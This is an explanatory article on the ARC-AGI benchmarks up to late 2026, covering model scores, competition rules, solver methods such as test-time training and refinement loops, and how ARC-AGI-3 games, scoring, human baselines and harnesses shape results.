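For five years language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 5%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 18%. Programs written for that year's competition did much better, and the best scored 55.5% on the private set.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced results for an unreleased version of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, takes a sample to be an independent run on the same prompt, with the most common answer chosen.

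The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) for 100 tasks, and the larger run used 5.7 billion. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computing went into more samples, not longer ones. This version of o3 never had a price, so ARC Prize estimates the cost from the price of a later model. Its current estimates are $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger. Earlier estimates ranged from $20 to $200 for the smaller run and from $3,460 to $20,000 for the larger. Paying a person to solve a task cost about $5.

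### Adaptation or costly search

Chollet, who had long argued that language models could not do this, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". In his view, earlier models stored a huge number of small procedures and fetched whichever one matched the prompt, but could not combine them into a new one. Developers had scaled up their models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but ARC scores had hardly improved. He concluded that o3 must be doing something new, and guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, using another model to judge which were promising. OpenAI had not disclosed the method, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought o3 might be just a single language model writing out its reasoning.

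Pfister and Jud drew the opposite conclusion, attributing o3's score to knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence. They argue that all ARC tasks are one kind of problem, solved by combining a few operations from a small, fixed set. The examples also let a solver check any candidate rule before submitting an answer, so a system with enough computing power can try enormous numbers of poor candidates. Most problems outside mathematics don't allow this. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, finds out only after the drink is spoiled. The grids also provide a useful way to represent the situation, and finding one is the hardest part of many real problems.

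They are largely right about the format, but massive trial and error is a poor explanation of o3's score. o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task, and about 170 times as much computing added only 12 points. Chollet and colleagues had estimated that a system in which GPT-4o writes programs and tests them on the examples would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%. According to Chollet, o3 wrote its candidate rules in ordinary language and could not run them on the grids. It may have considered many rules within each sample, but far fewer than 100 million.

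Mitchell took a position between the two. She first called the method "brute-force compute", then settled on "heuristic search", because the language model proposes sensible candidates instead of trying everything. She mainly objected that o3 did not meet the assumptions that made ARC interesting to her. A solver was supposed to need little computing and hardly any practice, but OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 public training tasks. She also asked whether o3 could use the same concepts in variations of a task or outside the grids, which no ARC score can show.

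The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 provides a partial check on the effect of practice, because OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Both scores are far above o1-preview's 18%, so most of the progress since then did not depend on direct practice, though the model may have picked up public ARC material indirectly. Both are also well below 75.7%, but the released o3 was a different model from the one that achieved that score and used less computing at test time, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the missing practice.

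### From near zero to near the ceiling on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 was a better test of the two sides' claims because it changed the difficulty but kept the format. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computing. The Decoder reported a score of about 4% for the December version of o3, at roughly $200 per task. The released o3 scored 2.9% at $2.52 per task, and GPT-4.5, a large model without extended reasoning, scored zero. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise.

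These results fit neither view well. If o3 had only mastered the grid format, it should have kept more of its advantage on new grids, while a general ability to adapt to new tasks should have let it handle a few interacting rules. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that o3 had gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence, but very inefficiently. The gain seems to have been real but limited to rules with few parts.

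That limit did not last. At the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.90 per task, about the same as the average participant in the human study. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June 2026. The table shows some of ARC Prize's results from October and November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
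| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Reflection Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% |

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer rank the best models. Between June and November 2026, ten entries tied at 98.5%, which suggests they may all be failing the same one or two tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is close to the same limit for the best models but still separates smaller models well.

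Beam 1.0 scores almost the same on ARC-AGI-1 as the December 2024 version of o3 did with six samples, but about six times as high on ARC-AGI-2. Newer models may be better at combining rules, or their developers may have had more ARC-AGI-2 material to train them on. The scores fit either explanation. Pfister and Jud's main objection also still applies, because even a perfect score would come from problems in which the solver can check a rule against the examples before answering.

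## How programs solve the ARC puzzles

A program can check a rule against the examples, but it must first come up with the rule. The designer can build in the knowledge this requires, or the program can learn it in earlier training or work it out from the examples during the test. ARC was meant to measure the last of these, but a score reflects all three.

### The contest and its limits

Researchers developed many of the methods for a yearly contest that the ARC Prize Foundation runs on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions. Entries run without internet access, so they cannot query a commercial model. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) lists the other limits as four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors (GPUs) and at most 12 hours for 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. That allows an average of 12 minutes on one GPU per task.

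The names of the task sets are confusing. The public leaderboard that Kaggle shows during the contest uses scores from the semi-private half of the hidden tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Scores on the private half determine the final ranking. The public evaluation set is not part of the contest, and scores on it are the weakest evidence because designers can study its tasks while building a solver.

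### Search over programs in a hand-made language

The oldest method searches through programs in a small language designed for the puzzles. For the ◇ problem, suppose the language can join two strings and reverse a string. If a program must use each input string once and may reverse at most once, there are eight possible programs. The search runs all eight on AB ◇ CD, and only the program that reverses the second string and then attaches the first to its end gives the correct answer, DCAB. That program also gets the other two cases right, so the solver applies it to the new problem.

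The search found the rule during the test, but the designer made it easy to find by including reversal in the language. In a language that could only join strings and remove their first letters, a program for the same rule would need a loop, making it longer and therefore much harder to find.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports that searches of this kind dominated work on ARC from 2020 to 2022. No neural network scored above 1% in the first contest. Researchers first brought neural networks into program search by adapting a system named DreamCoder to ARC and using a trained model to choose which programs to try first.

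Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, returned to the purely symbolic approach with AlexNot, which has no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses a task's examples, meaning a short one that leaves few errors. In the ◇ problem, "reverse the second string and attach the first" is shorter than a list of the answers. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the better candidates and varies them, and guides this search with hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It produces a range of likely answers, and a person can read all of its reasoning.

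AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three private scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. The comparison favors AlexNot because its designers could see the tasks it was scored on. Its score is still high for a program with no training, and is due partly to the search and partly to the designers' choice of pattern-matchers.

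### Training on varied copies of the examples

A neural network can also change its weights during the test, a method called test-time training. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* dates the first successful entries to 2023. They used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained them further on each task's examples before answering. By the end of 2024 the best private score on ARC-AGI-1 had risen from 33% to 55.5%. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) attribute the winning entries of both 2024 and 2025 to this method.

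Two to five pairs of grids are too few to train on, so the program makes altered copies of them. It can turn every grid in a task upside down or swap two colors throughout, and the rule usually still holds. In the task about matching holes, for example, a gray shape with two holes still takes the color of the rectangle with two holes after either change.

NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won in 2025 with an entry built mainly on this method. Its central component is a version of the language model Qwen3 with four billion weights, and the team cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, including one for each color. Before the contest they trained it on 3.26 million samples made from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. Nguyen and Trinh describe how the released version then handles each task:

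1. It makes 128 copies of the examples, using eight rotations and reflections and 16 recolorings, and trains a small set of added weights on them. These weights start afresh for every task.
2. It rewrites the test input in 16 versions.
3. For each version it builds the output grid token by token, following every option as long as the sequence so far has a probability above 20%. At most four complete grids can pass that limit.
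4. It converts the candidates back to the original colors and orientation, then has the model rate how probable each one is in eight new versions of the task.
5. It ranks the candidates by how often the search found them and how probable the model rated them, and submits the top two.

A model that has found the rule should give the same answer however the grids are turned, while wrong answers tend to differ from one version to the next. The fourth and fifth steps use this difference to choose an answer without knowing the right one. On the contest's hardware, the whole procedure took one GPU about 9 to 23 minutes per task.

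NVARC scored 24.03% on the private tasks, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. Their model fills in hidden cells and then repeatedly improves its guesses, while NVARC's writes the grid in order. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, also using test-time training.

In AlexNot's most quoted result, Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's solution and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which they take as proof that symbolic and neural methods do better together. NVARC's released model alone averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks in four runs by Nguyen and Trinh. The gain of under three points is encouraging, but it could be mostly luck. NVARC had earlier reported 27.64% on hidden tasks, so scores on different hidden sets can differ by a few points without any change in the solver. Nguyen and Trinh also found that repeated runs of a single NVARC configuration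 vary with a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

### Writing and revising solutions

A refinement loop usually improves a candidate solution rather than the model's weights. The programmer Jeremy Berman first had a language model write many Python functions for each task. His system ran the functions on the examples, ranked them by how well they did and asked the model to improve the best ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

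For ARC-AGI-2, Berman switched from Python to plain English. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he explains that many of the new rules require judgments about context, which make the code long and brittle. One model now writes instructions, and a second tests them by following them on the example inputs. With xAI's Grok-4, the system solved 79.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, for roughly $8.42 each, but only 29.4% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Eric Pang kept Python but had his system build a library of useful program parts as it worked. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists his scores as 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $2.56 per task, and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

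These systems call commercial models over the internet, so they could not enter the contest. But the same model can take the test with and without the loop, which shows how much the loop helps. ARC Prize (2025) verified that a loop by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. The AI company Imbue (2026) tried one loop on several models. In its own tests on ARC-AGI-2, the open model Kimi K2.5 went from 12.1% to 34.0% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4%, each for under $3 per task.

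The loop finds the rule during the test, but the model's earlier training determines which candidates it generates. If none of them is close, the loop has nothing to improve. The SOAR system, which also trains a model on its own attempts at writing programs, solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months spent extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2. The work ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set, about two of 120 tasks.

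A program may also reproduce every example and still fail on the test input. "Join the strings and reverse everything" would do this if the second ◇ case were the only example given. Checking code is at least exact, whereas a failed check of English instructions may mean either that the rule is wrong or that the second model followed it badly.

### Networks trained from scratch

A network can solve some ARC puzzles without a language model's training. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has seven million weights, less than a five-hundredth as many as NVARC. It keeps a current answer and a separate set of numbers that serves as a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle and the current answer, then updates the answer from the scratchpad. It runs this cycle up to 16 times. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive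 Models* (2026) raised these scores to 50.0% and 8.3% with a modified design.

Chollet and colleagues call this approach "zero-pretraining", because the training that matters for a task happens at test time. The label fits TRM and its successor less well, because they also trained on ConceptARC, a separate collection of puzzles in the same format.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a network with only 76,000 weights that learns each puzzle from scratch. The weights start at random values, and the network trains on that one puzzle for about 20 minutes on a home computer's graphics card. Like AlexNot, it looks for a short description of the puzzle, but it adjusts weights gradually instead of searching through programs. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Since it learned nothing from other puzzles, any knowledge it did not get from a puzzle's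 own examples came from its designers, who chose its structure with such puzzles in mind.

Mithil Vakde's system trains a small transformer from scratch on the public training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. It learns a separate code for each puzzle so that the network can tell them apart. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the run took an hour and a half on one consumer GPU. It cost less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

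Vakde says that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. If so, the network can learn what a hole or a reflection is from hundreds of other puzzles, and only has to learn from the puzzle itself how to combine them. CompressARC doesn't learn from other puzzles, which may explain much of the difference between its 20% and the network's 44%.

A low cost per task can also leave out earlier training. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model with 150 million weights that solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks in about 0.85 GPU-seconds each. The paper estimates the cost at about $0.0007 per task, based on a comparison with a commercial model's price. That is less than half of Vakde's cost per task, but it covers only the computing during the test and not the developers' earlier training of the model on a curated collection of ARC-style data, whereas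 Vakde's 67 cents covered all the training as well.

### Small networks and large puzzle collections

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in the 2026 contest. Under the contest's rules, this leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks. The released NVARC model has about fifty times as many weights and averaged 28.96% on the same tasks.

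| System | Weights | Training before it meets the test tasks | Score | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, released model | 4 billion | General text, then 104,539 puzzles | 28.96% (mean of four runs) | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
| The 2026 network | 76 million | No general language training | 35.69% | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
| AlexNot | None | None | 13.33% | ARC-AGI-2, public |
| Vakde | A small transformer | None | 44% | ARC-AGI-1, public |
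| CompressARC | 76,000 | None | 20% | ARC-AGI-1, public |

A small network can still need an enormous number of puzzles, so the 35.69% is not necessarily a victory for efficient learning over large collections of data. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with only about 200 million weights that was trained on more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks. Training from scratch rules out help from general text but not from millions of generated puzzles. Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on how much relevant information went into the solver, which the number of weights does not measure.

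Vakde's result is stronger evidence of efficient learning because he used only about a thousand human-made puzzles. But the tasks were easier and their answers were public, and his 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 is far below the scores of entries that used much more data. Nobody has yet shown that a solver can do well on ARC-AGI-2 with so little training data.

### The jump in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of the last ARC-AGI-2 contest on December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private tasks, nearly four times the previous year's winning score. Tufa Labs came second. Four teams passed 85%, the foundation's target for its Grand Prize. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) notes that Chen's Grand Prize was the first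 the contest had awarded.

Neither article explains how Chen's system works. Faisal attributes the year's progress, on this test and on ARC-AGI-3, to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, terms that could describe almost any of the methods above. The score shows that an offline program can solve nearly all of the private tasks, but it is unclear how much of the work took place before the test.

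Nguyen and Trinh tested three open models within the same limits, in 189 runs on the semi-private tasks. Improving NVARC's model brought only modest gains, from 28.96% to an average of 33.06%. Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model, rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, and most of that gain came from better use of the 12 hours. They capped the length of the model's reasoning, gave every test input one long attempt before any second attempt, and had the model follow each answer with a Python program that could be checked against the examples.

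At this speed the hardware could produce about 62,000 tokens for each test input, so time was the main constraint. The unmodified model had scored 42.36% when ARC Prize tested it without a time limit, so the procedure mostly recovered an ability the model already had.

Their best score, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion weights, about six billion of which it uses for each token. The model consists largely of interchangeable blocks, and the researchers removed more than 40% of those in each layer to free up memory for more and longer attempts. By fitting a stronger general model into the same machines, they scored nearly twice as high as the released NVARC model. This supports Chollet and colleagues' judgment in January 2026 that engineering was by then the main obstacle to high accuracy on the ARC-AGI-2 format. They thought matching human efficiency would still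 take new scientific ideas.

### Learning the family and finding the rule

NVIDIA says that because its team had generated a varied collection of puzzles beforehand, the final models in its winning method only needed to "recognize and adapt patterns" and did not have to carry out a full program search. A critic of ARC could cite this description, since a solver prepared this way has learned the family of ARC puzzles in advance. Each hidden task still has its own rule, though, and the solver has to find it from a few examples.

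One way to separate the two kinds of learning is to give the same model the same tasks with and without training during the test. Nguyen and Trinh did this with a generator they wrote for a new family of grid puzzles. They gave 30 of its puzzles to the released NVARC model, which solved two without test-time training and six with it. On 18 test inputs from the public ARC-AGI-2 set, the model solved two without the training and three with it. Earlier practice on more than 100,000 puzzles helped little on the new family. Training on the examples seems to have helped, though the numbers are too small to show how much.

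They also tested whether more practice puzzles would help. Their generator produced 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules, no two of which behaved the same on a fixed set of test grids. They rejected any task that one of 12 simple shortcuts could solve. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised NVARC's average score to 31.72%, but a model trained on those records and all the generated tasks scored 28.61%.

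The likely reason is that the generated tasks did not look enough like ARC. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set, and every synthetic input had a color key along its border. If practice helps only when it resembles the test, then part of a high score reflects familiarity with this kind of puzzle. Alternatively, the model may already have gained all it could from synthetic tasks in its original training, which would explain the result without implying that high scores partly reflect familiarity.

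The larger reasoning models show a similar gap. Versions of Qwen3.8-27B trained for ARC solved 30% to 33% of the public evaluation inputs in single attempts, but only three to five of the 30 synthetic tasks. Their skill may be narrow, or the synthetic tasks may be harder. The synthetic tasks have larger grids, and nobody has tested them on people. Giving both sets to human volunteers would help to show which explanation is right.

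Preparation still affects scores when the test tasks are hidden. ARC Prize warned in 2025 that developers can overfit even a private test if its tasks are too similar to the public ones. A score of 91.25% on private tasks is good evidence that a program can find new rules within a family of puzzles it knows. To find out how well it learns a new family, a tester would have to use a different kind of puzzle and give developers no time to generate practice material for it.

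## Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, in which each task is a small video game without instructions. Developers had seen only a few sample games before the launch. The example pairs in the earlier ARC puzzles gave the solver all the evidence at the start, but a player of these games has to gather evidence by making moves and must also work out what counts as winning.

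### One game from the first move

In every game, the player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors. A program receives each cell as a number from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*. The controls are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, though a game may use only some of them. The screen doesn't change until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

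The game cd82 has a container and some paint. A player who tries the keys soon learns that one turns the container and another pours paint, but not what the paint is for. The player has to guess that a pattern in the top left corner is a target, and then copy it by turning the container the right way before pouring. The game's name is a meaningless code so that it gives no hint.

*ARC-AGI-3* divides the player's work into four abilities. Exploration is trying the keys to see what they do. Modeling is turning the results into rules that predict what happens next, such as how the container's position affects where the paint goes. Goal-setting is recognizing that the pattern in the corner is something to copy. Planning and execution is choosing a sequence of moves that copies it, and changing the plan if a move has an unexpected result.

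The first level of a game is a tutorial, easy enough that random moves sometimes win it. Later levels introduce new mechanics and combine them with the old ones. In the game ar25, the first level depends on mirrored movement, and the second also lets the player move the mirror's axis. Every game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 in total.

An in-house studio made the 135 games by hand. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration and kept 55 each for the semi-private and private sets. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, which limits how much practice on the public games helps. All 135 games assume only core knowledge, which here includes simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects act on purpose.

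The designers checked for duplicates by asking whether one program could solve two games and be no more than half the length of two separate programs combined. This test is a practical version of the relative complexity in Chollet's formula. They also played up to a million random moves in each game. They wanted random play to win a level beyond the tutorial no more than once in 10,000 tries.

### Counting moves

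Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE) starts with a score for each level that the agent completes:

Level score = (human baseline / agent's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and the agent takes 100, its efficiency is 10/100 and its score is (10/100)², or 1%. A level it does not complete scores zero.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an agent that completes only the first four gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average of the scores for all games.

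Squaring the ratio is the most debatable part of the formula. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, where the unsquared ratio would give 50%. The foundation considered 50% too generous for such a slow solution. But an agent that takes three times as many moves as the baseline has still learned how to win the level, and its score of 11% looks much like failure.

Squaring had little to do with the very low scores of early 2026, though. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. The agent in the example would have to stop after 50 moves and would score zero instead of 1%. Any level that an agent does complete is worth at least 4% of its weight, so a model with a total score of 0.5% must have left at least seven-eighths of the levels unfinished, by weight. It could get that score by winning only the first level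 of about six of the 55 semi-private games at human speed.

### The human baseline

The baseline comes from tests of members of the public in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's announcement of the data gives 458 participants, and a later post rounds the number to about 500. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the test only if at least two people completed all its levels.

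At launch, the baseline for a level was the number of moves made by the second-best first-time player, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published three weeks later, describes two problems with this scoring. In at least one level, players could not tell at the start which route was shortest, and one wrong guess made it impossible to finish in the fewest moves, so scoring well against the second-best player depended partly on luck. Players could also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still finish below 100%, because the cap kept their strong levels from making up for the weak one.

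The foundation changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level, and raised the cap on a level's score to 115%. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) ARC Prize estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, which is trivial for a person but as much as the best model's entire score at launch.

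The foundation used the second-best baseline when it announced its first results in March. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline as the median, but does not state whether the launch scores it lists were recalculated. They are below 1% in any case. All scores from May onward use the median.

On a hard level, the median is a stricter standard than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Only two of 12 players completed the public game sp80, so those two set the baseline for its last level. But players were paid for completing games, not for using fewer moves, so many may have used more moves than they needed.

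As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people solved each game. In the public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. This helps explain why OpenAI's estimate for the average tester was only 48%.

### How models failed in the spring

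At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not beat the leading score, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

To find out why, the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 recorded runs by these two models and published the results on May 1 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

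Most often, a model noticed what a key did but did not build a useful rule from it. In the game cd82, Opus learned by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for others that they knew from training. GPT-5.5 took ls20, which is about key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout, and in other runs models brought up Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The designers had tried to make knowledge of existing games useless, but it made these models play worse, because they used moves to test rules that did not apply.

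Completing a level could reinforce a model's wrong theory of the game. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, because the level was simple enough for that theory to work. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and scored 2.04% for the game. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood it, which is one reason to give later levels more weight.

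The two models had nearly opposite weaknesses. Opus settled on a theory quickly and held on to it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to describe the right idea but less likely to act on it. In ar25 it identified the mirror effect, then drifted through comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. (GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the foundation used a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.)

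### What the model remembers between moves

The analysis led OpenAI to look more closely at its own model's attempts, and it found a cause outside the model. A game consists of many separate requests to the model, and the harness decides what each request contains. In July, a turn in the standard harness worked like this:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid and a record of earlier moves, with the short notes that accompanied them.
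2. The model reasons in private, then writes a reply that ends with a move.
3. The harness makes the move and adds the reply and the new grid to the record.
4. It discards the private reasoning.
5. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, it deletes the oldest messages.

On its next turn, the model had a record of its actions and replies but not of its reasoning. If it had worked out how the container in cd82 affected the paint, it had to work that out again unless its reply included the conclusion. The instructions did mention that the whole reply would carry over. But a full grid has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for at most 42 grids, and some levels take more moves than that. The sixth level of vc33, for example, takes about 50.

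OpenAI replaced the last two steps with retained reasoning and compaction (a summary of the older messages), two settings from its own products. These settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and cut its output to a sixth. The model spent less time reasoning before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning.

Forgetting may also partly explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already answered, but it poorly explains why Opus kept using wrong theories.

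### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in the standard harness and in a new one, the Provider Adapter, which retains reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
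| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run in the adapter cost $18,817, and the best run in the standard harness cost $26,098. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

In the standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, probably because of what the harness retains. With private reasoning turned off, a model has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. On the low setting, it thinks in private, and the harness discards that reasoning. The score with the adapter and no reasoning was 96.7%. There would have been little private reasoning to retain in that case, so most of the gain probably came from better handling of the long record.

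Constantin notes that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which news reports widely compared, come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score still rose eightfold.

Astra's notes were also unusual. In the standard harness, each model decides what to write down for later turns and forgets the rest, which makes a compact notation especially useful. Astra made up its own shorthand. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that rotate and change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for two mechanisms identified by their color numbers. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", records which cell to click to rotate something. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language, and says they were more precise and dense than similar notes it had seen from other models.

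With the adapter and at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average used 51.7% fewer moves per level. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could complete the games, because it thought models would need much more exploration. Brute-force methods still do, but the best language models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

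### Scores at the end of 2026

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal, who also gives the December figures below, reports that the model used the adapter. Scores are from the semi-private games unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Model | When | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
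|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Since the April revision, a model can score 100% without matching the median player on every level, because extra credit on some levels can make up for a weak one. In a five-level game, an agent with the full 115% on each of the first four levels could take nearly 20% more moves than the median player on the last and still score 100%. ARC Prize has described a score of 100% as matching the median player on every level, which is not quite accurate.

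### Agents that write the rules as a program

Other harnesses give the model tools as well as a better memory. Two of them, Schema and Tycho, have the model write the rules of the game as a program. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho with a score of 100% on the public games.

After a few moves, the model writes code that takes a grid and a move and predicts the next grid. It compares the predictions with what happened in the game. If they differ, a rule is wrong or missing, and the model edits the code. Once the predictions match the game, the model can use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves before playing it in the game. This is much like a refinement loop for the ARC puzzles, except that the model has to collect its own examples. It also suits the scoring, because searching with the program uses no moves in the game.

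Astra worked in a similar way when ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way around. It then added one for combat, one for the patrols, and one that checked its predictions against the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

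NVIDIA's AVO, an agent system first used to speed up code for graphics processors, does not require an explicit program of the rules. It keeps a record of earlier results and reasoning, and a supervisor steps in when the agent stops making progress. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 moves and scored 100%. Another harness, VISTA, needed 7,542 moves with the same model. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with a simpler setup, mainly a file of past boards and ordinary tools for searching it and running scripts.

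Opus 5 scored only about 30% in the official test, but the difference does not measure AVO's contribution. NVIDIA warns that the runs also differed in reasoning setting and evaluation setup. The official score also came from the harder hidden games.

Results on the public games generally deserve much less weight. Teams report their own scores, and ARC Prize does not normally verify them. The foundation has also released a program that gets 100% on these games by replaying human moves. A perfect public score is therefore weak evidence of an ability to learn new games, though this doesn't suggest that NVIDIA's agent had the answers.

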